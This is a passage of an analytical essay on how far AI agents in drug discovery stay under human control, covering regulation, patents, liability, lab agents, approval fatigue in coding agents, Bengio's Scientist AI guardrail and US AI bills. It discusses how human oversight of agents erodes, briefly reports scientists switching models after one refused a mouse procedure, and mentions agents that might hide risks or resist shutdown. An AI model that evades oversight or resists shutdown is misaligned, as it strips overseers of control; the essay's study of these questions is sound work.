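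All three drugs date from before language-model agents could run laboratory instruments, so any contribution AI made to them was as a tool. Human review also need not take long, judging by Insilico's own figures. Its projects between 2021 and 2024 took about 13 months on average to reach a candidate and required about 70 new molecules. If chemists had spent half a day reviewing each batch of ten, the reviews would have taken 3.5 days, or less than 1 per cent of the project's duration.

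### What regulators ask for

The FDA, the US drug regulator, mainly considers AI when a company submits evidence that depends on it. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on how to show that a model is credible, meaning trustworthy for a particular use. Under the guidance, the company defines the question and the model's role, assesses the risk, and plans tests to match. It then runs the tests, documents the results, and decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

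The risk of using a model depends on how much it influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, the risk is high because a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction and a model alone determines which trial participants can go home without 24 hours of monitoring. In another, a model checks how full vials are, but the factory also measures a sample from each batch before release. This independent measurement reduces the model's influence, so the company has less to prove about the model.

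FDA guidance is not binding even when final, but a company that ignores it risks having its evidence rejected. That risk gives companies a reason to keep some check besides the model, though not necessarily a human one.

In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) jointly published ten principles for using AI in drug development. The principles, set out in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), include a clearly defined role for the AI, oversight in proportion to the risk, and tests of the whole system, including how people work with it. They are voluntary, and FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* describes them as something companies "can consider". The law firm McGuireWoods expects formal guidance to follow (*FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*).

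A defined role suits a tool better than it suits an agent that chooses its own subtasks, because a role that changes between runs is hard to test. But the principles do not require a person to approve each step.

Older rules already apply to agents in some settings. IntuitionLabs (2026) reports that in April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a company whose AI agents had drafted product specifications without adequate review.

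Early discovery falls almost entirely outside these rules. The FDA's draft explicitly excludes it, and the joint principles list only the later phases, starting with the nonclinical studies that companies do before human trials. Minutes from EMA (2026) show that in June officials were still discussing whether to write AI guidance even for nonclinical work. In a 2024 paper, EMA gave a sensible reason for leaving discovery alone: a model that performs badly there mainly hurts the company using it.

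The later tests might even encourage autonomy in discovery. If a company expects animal studies to catch a toxic molecule, it has less reason to have a chemist check for toxicity first. But those studies come too late to protect a technician from something dangerous the software made in the laboratory.

### Annex 22 and models that vary

Europe has proposed much stricter rules for factories. Draft Annex 22, an addition to the EU's guidelines on manufacturing medicines, covers AI that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these critical uses, it allows only models that are *static* (they have stopped learning) and *deterministic* (they always give the same output for the same input). This excludes language models. For less critical work, a factory may use generative AI if qualified people check that the output suits its purpose.

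A factory cannot rely on its test of a model if the model keeps learning afterwards. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) describes further problems with language models. A manufacturer usually doesn't know what data a language model was trained on, so it cannot prove that the test questions were absent from that data. The model's explanations may also be rationalisations, and its probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true.

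These limits concern how predictable a model is rather than how autonomously it acts. A frozen model could qualify even if it rejected faulty vials overnight without human supervision or approval. In practice, the draft would still keep most research agents out of critical manufacturing because they run on language models, which could not qualify even to answer a single critical question.

The draft also lets a company test a model less if a person makes the final decision. Pharmaceutical Online explains that the company must then train that person and monitor their consistency, as it would for any manual process. But the draft requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a company that measures its inspectors' error rate might gather the evidence it needs to replace them.

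These limits may soften before they take effect. The 2025 consultation drew about 1,300 comments. ISPE, an industry association, asked regulators to allow learning and probabilistic models in critical uses. Many other commenters wanted rules based on the risk of each use instead of technology bans, according to GMP Publishing. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that EMA is reconsidering the exclusion and held a workshop on possible safeguards in the summer of 2026. The annex was still a draft in November, and EMA's June timetable puts publication in early 2027.

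### Who invented the molecule

Patent law gives companies a reason to keep people involved even as agents improve. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court ruled that an inventor must be human, after the computer scientist Stephen Thaler named an AI system as the inventor in two patent applications. The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in 2023.

Under US patent law, an inventor is someone who *conceives* the invention, which means forming a definite idea of it in complete, working form. For a new chemical compound, courts have required knowledge of its structure and of a way to make it, so wanting a molecule that binds more tightly is not enough.

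In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its 2024 guidance on AI-assisted inventions. The earlier guidance used a test for joint inventors, which required a person to have contributed significantly. The new guidance classes AI as an instrument, much like laboratory equipment, and requires only that a person conceived the invention in the ordinary sense.

In the earlier example of a drug campaign, a chemist who draws a molecule and uses a predictor to estimate its binding has a strong claim to be the inventor. When the assistant proposes the structure and the chemist accepts or changes it, the claim is weaker, especially if the chemist changes nothing. In the closed loop, robots may have made and tested the molecule before anyone knows its structure. The team knew what it wanted the molecule to do, but perhaps nobody conceived the molecule itself. A better agent worsens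 this problem by leaving less for a person to contribute.

The patent office normally presumes that an application names the right inventors, so the company may face no difficulty at first. But years later, a generic drug maker could challenge the patent on a drug that earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A court can invalidate a patent that names the wrong inventors if nobody can correct the names. The challenger might then use the agent's logs to show that the agent proposed the structure and that no person altered it.

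Still, a company needs a human contribution to each patented invention, not to each batch. It could run a closed loop for weeks and then have a chemist redesign the best molecule, or patent a use that a person had thought of. US law also blocks copies of a drug with a new active ingredient for several years, even if the drug has no patent, and an AI-designed drug can qualify. Patent law therefore gives companies a good reason to keep chemists involved at important points but little reason to have them approve everything.

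### Who is liable for a harmful drug

If a drug injures patients, the company that sells it is usually liable, whether a chemist or a program chose the molecule. A record of competent review could help the company show that it took reasonable care. But liability mainly gives companies a reason to avoid harm. If an agent with automatic checks made fewer dangerous mistakes than a chemist, liability would eventually give companies a reason to use the agent.

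Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies are involved. A drug maker might use one company's model to order experiments from another company's robots, and each could blame the others for a mistake. Everson (2026), in *Who's steering?*, treats how accountability passes between partners and platforms as a central problem for the industry. A revised EU directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 treats software as a product, so developers may also have to pay for harm their systems cause. Companies may respond with contracts that require a named person to authorise certain steps, which would preserve some reviews even if no regulator asked for them.

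### Which decisions people are likely to keep

The law assigns some decisions to people. US rules require a scientist or other qualified professional to direct each safety study that supports an application for a human trial. An ethics committee must approve the trial, and doctors are responsible for the patients in it. In the EU, a "qualified person" must certify each batch of a medicine before release. A better agent could do much of the work involved, but it would not remove any of these duties.

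| Stage | Main obstacle to autonomy | Likely arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a disease and target | Commercial judgement, and years of waiting for a result | People decide, with help from predictions |
| Designing and testing molecules | Errors and patents | Closed loops, with people involved at a few points |
| Safety studies before trials | Legal duties and standards of evidence | People direct the studies, and agents do more of the work |
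| Human trials | Ethics, consent and slow results | People decide on treatment, and agents prepare documents |
| Manufacturing | Rules on predictable models | Frozen models run some checks, and people release the product |

Animal research done only for discovery is less settled. According to ynet's *ה-AI חשש לפגוע בעכבר; המדענים נאלצו למצוא מודל אחר* (2026), Exin Therapeutics, an American biotechnology company, claims that an AI agent chose a gene therapy and injected it into the brain of a live mouse with epilepsy. The scientists first tried an Anthropic model, which refused to carry out the procedure because it might hurt the animal. They switched to another model, so the refusal only delayed the experiment.

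Designing and testing molecules is the stage most open to autonomy. Regulators mostly leave it alone, robots can already do much of the work, and software can catch many errors. Patent law is the only obstacle at this stage that would clearly remain if agents improved, and a company can satisfy it with occasional human contributions. A chemist's half-day review adds little time to 16 years of development, but at this stage the decision to require one is almost entirely the company's.

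## How confinement loosens step by step

A company that is free to drop its chemist's review may do so without ever formally deciding to. One team connects a binding predictor to an agent to save typing. A supplier's update lets its software run the experiments it used to suggest. The chemist has more batches to approve each week and starts approving them without reading them. Each change has a sensible reason, and together they can produce a closed loop that nobody proposed.

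### Narrow models under an agent

Developers don't need to change a predictor for an agent to use it. A chemist who asks for a prediction reads it and decides what to do, while an agent uses it directly to choose its own next step. Bioprocess Online's *How CZ Biohub's AI Agents Might Assist Drug Developers Beyond R&D* (2025) describes an early case, the Virtual Lab, in which researchers combined language-model agents with prediction programs like AlphaFold.

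*El Agente Fármaco* (Müller, Vakili and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger collection of programs, most of which do one narrow job. An agent built at the University of Toronto with the chip maker NVIDIA takes a goal in everyday language and chooses among them. Boltz-2 predicts how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, DiffDock predicts the molecule's position when bound, and ADMET-AI predicts how the body will absorb it and whether it is toxic. Other programs generate molecules or search suppliers' catalogues. The agent keeps the results in a database, looks up what it needs and picks the next calculation. A single request can send hundreds of molecules through a program without a separate decision on each.

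How much the agent decides depends largely on what the user types. In one project, the user wanted molecules that bind to the protein PGK2 but not to its close relative PGK1. In one long message, the user set the order of the programs and the pass mark at each stage, and told the agent to keep going without asking. The agent was to stop after five successful molecules, three attempts or 800 molecules in total, whichever came first. Over about seven hours it generated 369 molecules. Of these, 76 passed the filters for drug-like properties, 58 also touched the right part of PGK2 in the predicted pose, and five passed the final test.

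Another user left far more decisions to the agent. The task was to rank 105 molecules that might block a bacterial enzyme by their predicted binding and drug properties. The agent devised the scoring system and revised the thresholds as it went. It also checked each molecule's position and found that the one with the best binding score was nowhere near the target site. The ranking took 49 minutes and cost 64 cents in language-model fees. Earlier in the same project, the user had approved a step chosen by the agent with the instruction "Run the recommended next step."

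In a third project, on a protein involved in a rare bone cancer, the agent worked from two messages with "no human decision about chemistry at any stage". It generated 705 molecules and narrowed them to 34. Members of the team had already picked 39 compounds for the same target without the agent, and a standard docking program scored the two sets about equally. Nobody has yet tested the agent's molecules in a laboratory, so the comparison shows only that the agent can match experts on estimated binding.

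The PGK2 run also shows how a faulty check can go unnoticed when nobody reviews the work between stages. The user had asked the agent to confirm that two programs placed each molecule in the same position. All five winners passed this check, but an audit after the run found that the software had laid the two copies of the molecule on top of each other before measuring the distance between them, so the check could not detect a difference in position.

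The final test was also flawed. The user wanted molecules that bind PGK2 about three times as tightly as PGK1, and set this target as a difference of 0.477 between two scores. But Boltz-2 reported its scores on a stretched scale, where 0.477 means only about 2.2 times. On the intended scale, two of the five winning molecules miss the target, so the agent should have started a third attempt instead of stopping. The user's limits were clear and the agent followed them, but the result was not what the user had asked for. Müller and colleagues expect that chemists will no longer need to check by hand whether predicted poses agree, but that is the check that failed here.

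They also tested El Agente Fármaco on 22 computational tasks, such as finding a protein's binding pocket or ranking 48 molecules. They compared it with a version that had no database and with Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, which could use the same scientific software. All three ran on the same language model, and another model scored the results out of ten. El Agente Fármaco averaged 8.67, Codex 8.41 and the version without a database 8.30. The confidence intervals overlap, so it is unclear which is best. No chemist did the tasks for comparison.

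For confinement, the near-tie matters more than the ranking. A coding agent not designed for chemistry did almost as well once it had access to the right programs, at a median cost of 30 cents per run. A company that owns good predictors and pays for a coding agent therefore already has most of what it needs to make the predictors part of an agent, and one employee could do this in an afternoon without asking anyone.

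El Agente Fármaco cannot yet make or test a molecule. Müller and colleagues write that such agents will reach their full value only when they can also order experiments, and they propose connecting theirs to robots for synthesis and testing. This would create a closed loop, though the agent would call the robots just as it calls its other programs. The modular design of AgentD, a similar system, lets users easily add new models and programs, according to *Large Language Model Agent for Modular Task Execution in Drug Discovery* (2025).

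### Thousands of agents and one question

*The Virtual Biotech* (Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford University, hands over a different part of the work by organising agents like a drug company. A "Chief Scientific Officer" agent divides the user's question among agents that specialise in subjects such as genetics, chemistry or clinical data, then combines their answers. In the largest project, more than 37,000 agents annotated the results of 55,984 clinical trials. They found that drugs aimed at genes specific to certain cell types were 48 per cent more likely to reach the market.

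The user chooses the project's topic, but the agents decide how to divide the work and interpret each trial. Scripps AI Enablement's catalogue entry, *The Virtual Biotech*, rates the system "semi-autonomous" with human scientists in the loop. Those scientists can hardly check every annotation, which would take one person more than two years of full-time work at five minutes per trial. They could check a random sample of 400 trials in about a week, which would give a fair estimate of the error rate but leave most mistakes uncorrected.

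The Virtual Lab, an earlier project from the same group, used only a handful of agents. It designed 92 small antibody-like proteins against new variants of the COVID-19 virus, and two of them bound well to both the newer variants and the original, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026). People provided high-level oversight and did the laboratory work. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* reports that people wrote about 1 per cent of the written content. That figure understates their control, since one sentence from a person can set the goal of a whole project. The agents also depended on people to make the proteins, and those people could have refused.

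### From AlphaFold to laboratory agents

Developers also loosen confinement by releasing new versions. AlphaFold, which became famous in 2020, only makes predictions. In 2023 chemists began connecting language models to laboratory equipment. Coscientist, a GPT-4-based system from Carnegie Mellon University, searched the web, read instrument manuals and wrote the code for a robot to carry out two well-known types of reaction. People carried the plates between machines but did not make the decisions.

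Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, is a different system from the similarly named Coscientist. A scientist gives it a research objective, its agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament, and people choose which ones to test. It was more confined than Coscientist in that it had no control over laboratory equipment, but it took over part of the work of forming the research question, which Coscientist's users had done themselves.

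Robin, which the non-profit FutureHouse presented later in 2025, kept working after the experiments, though people still ran all of them. The survey *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) credits it with automating the intellectual steps of discovery, from background reading to experimental design. While looking for a treatment for a common cause of blindness, Robin picked out ripasudil, a glaucoma drug used in Japan. After people tested it on cells, Robin suggested sequencing the cells' RNA to find out how the drug worked, Clinical Laboratory International reports. Robin's developers estimate that it cut the thinking time in one cycle from around 900 hours to less than two.

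By July 2026 the Stanford agent Biomni could write and run its own code, and carry out multi-step analyses from a plain request, according to epocrates' *Stanford open-source AI agent runs biomedical lab research* (2026). Jure Leskovec, Biomni's senior author, told Refractor that an agent without tools is like a carpenter who can only talk (*First 'co-scientist' agent set to rapidly accelerate biomedical discoveries*). Other systems, such as GPT-5 at Ginkgo Bioworks and the University of Toronto's instrument agent, were already using laboratory equipment.

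| System | What it could do | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold (2020) | Predict a protein's shape | Everything else |
| Coscientist (2023) | Plan reactions and program a robot | Set the task and moved the plates |
| Google's AI co-scientist (2025) | Propose and rank hypotheses | Set the objective, then chose and ran the tests |
| Robin (2025) | Propose experiments, analyse results, propose more | Ran the experiments |
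| GPT-5 at Ginkgo (2026) | Design six rounds of experiments for robots | Set the goal, bought ingredients, fixed problems |

Different teams built the systems in the table, and each team gave up different limits, so the systems don't form a steady progression. But a laboratory could now combine a system that proposes hypotheses with one that runs robots, and each part would have a precedent.

A single product can change in the same way while its customers keep using it. Insilico Medicine sells PandaOmics, software for finding the proteins that a new drug should act on. According to Insilico (2026), PandaOmics gained a chat feature for asking questions about the scientific literature in March 2023. In July 2024, an internal version let people ask about the software's own results. PandaClaw, an agent that carries out complex analyses on request, followed in March 2026. A drug company that approved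 the chat feature in 2023 might not discuss safety again for what looks like an upgrade to software it already has.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio argued that AI for science was not agentic. He also warned that agents could lead to catastrophe and called for non-agentic systems to control them, according to Best of AI's *An AI 'godfather' is raising a red flag over AI agents* (2025). His description fit AlphaFold and most other AI that scientists were using, though Coscientist had already run its reactions. Eighteen months later, Stanford Medicine (2026) used the words "They're doers now" to introduce its own research agents.

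### Approvals that become routine

Even if nobody connects or upgrades anything, a review can fail because the reviewer stops paying attention. Psychologists call the habit of accepting a machine's advice without checking it *automation bias*. The best measurements of it among users of AI agents come from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code and can see how people use it.

Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Some of this difference may exist because people who distrust the agent probably stop using it before their 750th session.

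Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the users who still saw the requests approved 97 per cent of them. Most requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. To test whether they were, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

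In the earlier example of a 50-step task, a check every ten steps raised the chance of a sound result from 61 to 95 per cent, but only because the reviewer caught nine in ten faulty blocks. A reviewer who catches only 13.6 per cent of them would raise it only to 65 per cent, and the company would still have to pay for the review and wait for it.

Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing most approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. On 14 August 2026 the check became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, except where users had chosen another setting. The company has a commercial interest in the change, because customers get more work from an agent that doesn't wait for them. Its testers also had little to lose, because they were working on other people's code in a test environment. But these weaknesses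 can't fully explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6 and 89 per cent.

The switch loosened confinement without a decision by the user. Someone who had never touched the settings went from approving each action to approving almost none. That user may well be safer, but the same kind of update could just as easily reach a chemist who would not be.

### Whether laboratories would go the same way

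This evidence may not carry over to laboratories at all, and Anthropic cautions that its findings on Claude Code may not hold in other fields. Programmers can usually undo a mistake, and Anthropic classed only 0.8 per cent of the agent actions it sampled as irreversible. Almost every physical step in a laboratory uses up material that can't be recovered, so a chemist has more reason to read each approval request carefully. A chemist also faces fewer requests. The drug campaign in the earlier examples needs 15 approvals in total, while a programmer can get through 50 in one session.

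The form of a request may also affect how carefully people review it. Claude Code's users refused only 3 per cent of requests to perform a single action, but rejected 39 per cent of plans. A list of twenty molecules with a reason for each is more like a plan, so a chemist might keep reading it carefully. But a chemist who approves a bad batch finds out days later, if at all, and so gets much less practice at spotting mistakes than a programmer, who can run a test and learn within seconds whether the code works.

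In the closest case from the drug industry, a European manufacturer's quality team approved all of an AI tool's risk ratings. Each rating looked plausible on its own, so the approvals don't show that the team had stopped paying attention.

Anthropic's data also include some laboratory work. One of the riskier groups of actions involved moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals. The agents appeared to be following explicit instructions, and their autonomy score was 2.9 out of 10. Anthropic could not tell whether the containers were real or part of a simulation.

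### Limits that held

Loosening one limit on an agent need not loosen the others. In another El Agente Fármaco project, the agent had a great deal of freedom with cheap calculations but very little with expensive simulations. A user asked it for improved versions of a molecule that blocks the protein TYK2 and told it to leave the expensive simulations for later. The agent made 264 tool calls over five days. The user reviewed the protein structure, the candidate molecules and the length of each run before authorising the first two simulations. The outside company that ran the simulations at first rejected a third because the account was out of credits.

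These limits cover only what someone thought to specify. In a separate test on the same protein, the user asked for "the first 6 most interesting calculations" without saying how long they should run. The software used its default, so the main part of each simulation was 1/200 as long as the one a user had specified in a parallel session. One of the six calculations failed, and another gave a result with the wrong sign.

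Programmers also seem to keep the larger decisions for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that people made roughly 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. If laboratories follow this pattern, people will continue to choose the research question. Who will choose the next experiment is less clear, because that decision is partly about what to do and partly about how to do it.

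Experienced users may supervise better even though they approve fewer actions individually. In Anthropic's February study, users with about ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9 per cent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong, but The Decoder reported that they "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers. Better supervision would depend on the extra interruptions coming at the right moments, which the study didn't measure.

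The expertise study indirectly supports Anthropic's view. Experts let Claude Code take about 12 actions per message, compared with five for novices, and their sessions were about twice as likely to end in a verified success. However, Claude judged both the users' expertise and the outcome from the same transcripts, so a smooth session could have made its user look more expert.

### Telling erosion from justified trust

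A chemist who stops reviewing every batch may have good reason to trust the agent or may simply have got used to it, and the number of reviews doesn't show which. Suppose a chemist used to review all 100 batches and caught nine of the ten faulty ones, but now reviews only 20.

| What changed | Faulty batches | Faulty batches that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet, all 100 reviewed | 10 | 1.0 |
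| Agent improved, chemist picks the 20 riskiest | 2 | 0.2 |
| Agent improved, chemist picks 20 at random | 2 | 1.6 |
| Agent no better, chemist picks 20 at random | 10 | 8.2 |

In the second row, the chemist's trust is justified if both faulty batches are among the 20. In the last row, the company has eight times as many undetected faults as before, but its records show the same 80 per cent fall in reviews. To tell the two cases apart, someone other than the chemist has to check a sample of the unreviewed batches. The company could also plant an obvious mistake now and then, as Anthropic did, to see whether the chemist still catches it.

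The timing of the change also helps distinguish justified trust from habit. Justified trust should grow when the agent improves and shrink when the company gives it a new model or an unfamiliar kind of chemistry, while habit would grow steadily regardless. Anthropic's figures are mixed. Among its own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, which looks like justified trust. But among all users, the longest stretches of unsupervised work rose smoothly over three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that users were gradually building trust in an agent that could already do more than they allowed, but the curve would look the same if they were gradually ceasing to pay attention.

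## Ways to keep confined systems in use

Planting mistakes and auditing unreviewed batches costs money, and a company that does neither can work a little faster and cheaper than one that does both. A company can afford to keep taking these precautions if they cost almost nothing or if its rivals have to pay for them too. Yoshua Bengio hopes to build a system that meets the first condition, while laws and agreements between scientists aim to meet the second.

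### Bengio's Scientist AI

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed *Scientist AI*, a system that would explain and predict the world without preferring any outcome. Its *world model* generates theories that could explain the available data, and its *inference machine* uses those theories to answer questions. To account for uncertainty, the world model gives each theory a probability, and the inference machine averages over all the theories instead of relying on the most likely one.

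If $D$ is the data, $t$ a theory and $x$ a question, the probability of the answer $y$ is

$$P(y\mid x,D)=\sum_{t}P(y\mid x,t)\,P(t\mid D)$$

The factor $P(t\mid D)$ is the probability of the theory given the data, which is higher for simple theories that fit well.

Suppose the drug company's software proposes heating a new mixture. Under one theory, which has a probability of 90 per cent, the risk of a runaway reaction is 0.1 per cent. Under another, which has a probability of 10 per cent, the risk is 20 per cent. The weighted average is about 2.1 per cent, whereas a program that relied on the more likely theory would report 0.1 per cent. If the laboratory then ran ten tiny trials with the same risk and nothing happened, the probability of the second theory would fall to 1.2 per cent and the estimated risk to 0.3 per cent.

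A real system would have far too many theories to sum over exactly, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum. The risk estimates would be only as accurate as that approximation.

Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, says agency depends on three things: intelligence, the pursuit of goals, and *affordances*, meaning the actions open to a system. Its Scientist AI is supposed to have intelligence but no goals, and its only action is to answer. Ordinary training makes this difficult. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) warns that systems trained to imitate people and optimise for outcomes can become goal-directed without anyone intending it. Bengio's team therefore wants the model to treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, without assuming that it is true. This would also help chemists, since many published results turn out to be wrong.

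By late 2026 LawZero seems to have produced more theory than software. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026 it published a mathematical safety case for a predictor that answers honestly and pursues no goals. Its researchers have also studied existing models, including whether a model could detect its own training from noise in its internal calculations. In November Be Giant still described the honest system as something researchers were building.

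Bengio argues that this kind of safety need not make a system less capable. LawZero's researchers write that understanding "of arbitrary depth and scope" can be separated from preferences about what happens. This is quite plausible for scientific work, because a system without goals could still estimate what each possible experiment would reveal and list the most informative ones for a chemist.

But a capable design still needs funding. Critics object that the leading models are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. LawZero's initial funding was less than a fifth of what Warp Sciences raised for a chemistry laboratory with no public product. Donors fund the work for now, and drug companies could not buy a Scientist AI in 2026 because none was for sale.

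### From guardrail to agent

Bengio plans to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail for agents that other companies have built. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. With a limit of 1 per cent, the guardrail would have stopped the company from heating its mixture until after the ten small trials. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes a non-agentic system that would watch, judge and block models already in use.

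A guardrail like this would be much easier to keep under competition than a chemist's review. Suppose it checks each batch almost instantly, wrongly blocks one in 20, and sends the blocked ones to a chemist for half a day. In the fast laboratory, where a cycle takes one day, the average cycle would grow to 1.025 days. The company would complete 356 cycles a year, compared with 365 without any checks and 243 if a chemist reviewed every batch. A rival that refused to use the guardrail would complete less than 3 per cent more cycles and would have more accidents.

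However, the chemist would then see only the blocked batches, so the laboratory would be running a closed loop with a safety check. Although the guardrail is itself a tool, using it removes one of the better reasons for keeping the agent confined. Bengio might accept this, since his main worry is agents with dangerous goals, but it would not satisfy someone who wants people to choose the experiments.

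In the next stage of his plan, Scientist AI becomes the basis for agents. This takes only a small technical step. A program can use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal and how likely it is to do harm, then carry out the best of the safe ones. The combined system is an agent even though the predictor still only answers questions. Branwen and Armstrong would expect this to happen to a good tool. The system could still be much safer than today's agents if the predictor has no stake in the outcome, because the predictor would have no reason to hide a risk or resist a shutdown.

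So even if Scientist AI works, its users will need some other reason to keep it as a tool. Bengio doesn't expect the market to provide one. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he called the pressure to automate work and reduce costs "irresistible", and he doesn't think a technical solution alone is enough. In *Introducing LawZero*, written when he founded the organisation, he also wrote that competition between companies and countries was pushing them to speed up without enough caution.

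### What the American bills would reach

A law can remove the advantage of refusing reviews. In the earlier example of two drug companies racing for the same target, company A was three days ahead. If a law made both companies keep all 15 reviews, A would still be three days ahead, and both would finish 7.5 days later than they would in closed loops. Patients would wait an extra week for the drug, if it turned out to work.

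*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on advanced AI that were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, is the strictest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Office of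 Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also promised civil penalties.

These bills are about the companies that develop the most powerful models, while confinement depends mostly on the laboratories that use them. The table applies the bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, to events in a laboratory.

| Event | What the bills would do |
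|---|---|
| A drug maker wants to use a new frontier model | SAFE and MONITOR would make the developer get it through checks first |
| The drug maker connects the approved model to its robots | Probably nothing |
| An AI company runs an unreleased model in its own laboratory | SAFE would require testing before internal use |
| A Bayesian optimiser or small chemistry model chooses experiments | Probably nothing |
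| An agent's mistake releases a toxic gas that injures neighbours | SAFE could make the model's developer liable |
| A chemist approves batches without reading them | Nothing |

Earlier versions had a similar scope. A sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act said it focused on only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that a June draft of a related bill covered only developers with gross revenue above $50 million. A university group that connects an existing model to its instruments wouldn't be covered.

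SAFE contains something close to a confinement rule. It would let CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department that evaluates AI, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. This would keep people involved when AI systems help build their successors, but the power as described would not cover research in other fields, such as a chemist's search for a better molecule.

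SAFE's timing is also a problem. The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of SAFE's provisions would take effect only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would take effect in July 2028. AWS plans to start selling its closed-loop laboratory system in the second half of 2027, so drug makers could have been using it for up to a year by then.

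Until then, developers face weaker rules. In June 2026 Trump signed an order calling on them to voluntarily submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). California already has a binding frontier AI law that centres on transparency. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California carries out the law to influence AI rules elsewhere.

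### Liability and sign-off

Holding AI developers liable for harm could affect laboratories indirectly. If OpenAI had to pay when its agent injured people near a customer's laboratory, its contracts might require all customers to have a person approve certain experiments. But a customer could avoid this requirement by switching to a model from a developer beyond the reach of American courts, or by running a free model on its own computers.

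Liability for the laboratory itself works only if the laboratory can pay. In the earlier race, company B could overtake A by accepting a 4 per cent chance of a disaster, and stood to lose 20 per cent of the prize by coming second. To make B hold back, a disaster would have to cost it five times the prize. A large drug company might manage to pay that, but a start-up would go bankrupt, and start-ups have the most reason to hurry. A regulator could require insurance, which would make a risky laboratory pay in advance through its premiums.

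The most direct rule would require a person to sign off before a laboratory makes anything new. None of the three bills, as described, includes such a rule, and drug regulators mostly leave early discovery alone. A regulator could still enforce it by demanding the sign-off records when a company applies to sell the drug. This would also bind foreign companies that want to sell in the United States. A company could comply by having a chemist sign everything without checking it, so inspectors would need to test the reviewers the way Anthropic tested its users.

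Suppliers can also check orders. Many companies that make DNA to order already screen requests for dangerous sequences, and members of an industry consortium have agreed to common standards. The companies pay for the screening themselves. Because customers can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, many biosecurity experts want governments to make screening compulsory.

The companies that such laws would restrict also help to shape them, and even a company that sincerely wants a rule to bind its rivals may prefer one that places little burden on itself. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. Stanciuc (2026)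 reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic agreed to revise the draft after the criticism.

### Three times biologists held back

Biologists have limited their own research several times, with mixed results.

| | Recombinant DNA | Edited human embryos | Mirror-image bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| What scientists gave up | Certain experiments for about seven months, then any work outside approved containment | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Building a living mirror-image cell |
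| Size of the prize | Enormous, including insulin made by bacteria | Small for most couples, who can have embryos screened instead | Fairly small, since chemists can make mirror-image molecules without a cell |
| How a breach comes to light | Colleagues and journalists | Births, trial records and journalists | Unclear, though few laboratories have the skills |
| Whether it lasted | The pause ended as planned, and the rules loosened within a few years | One scientist broke it in 2018, but the bans remained | Too early to tell |

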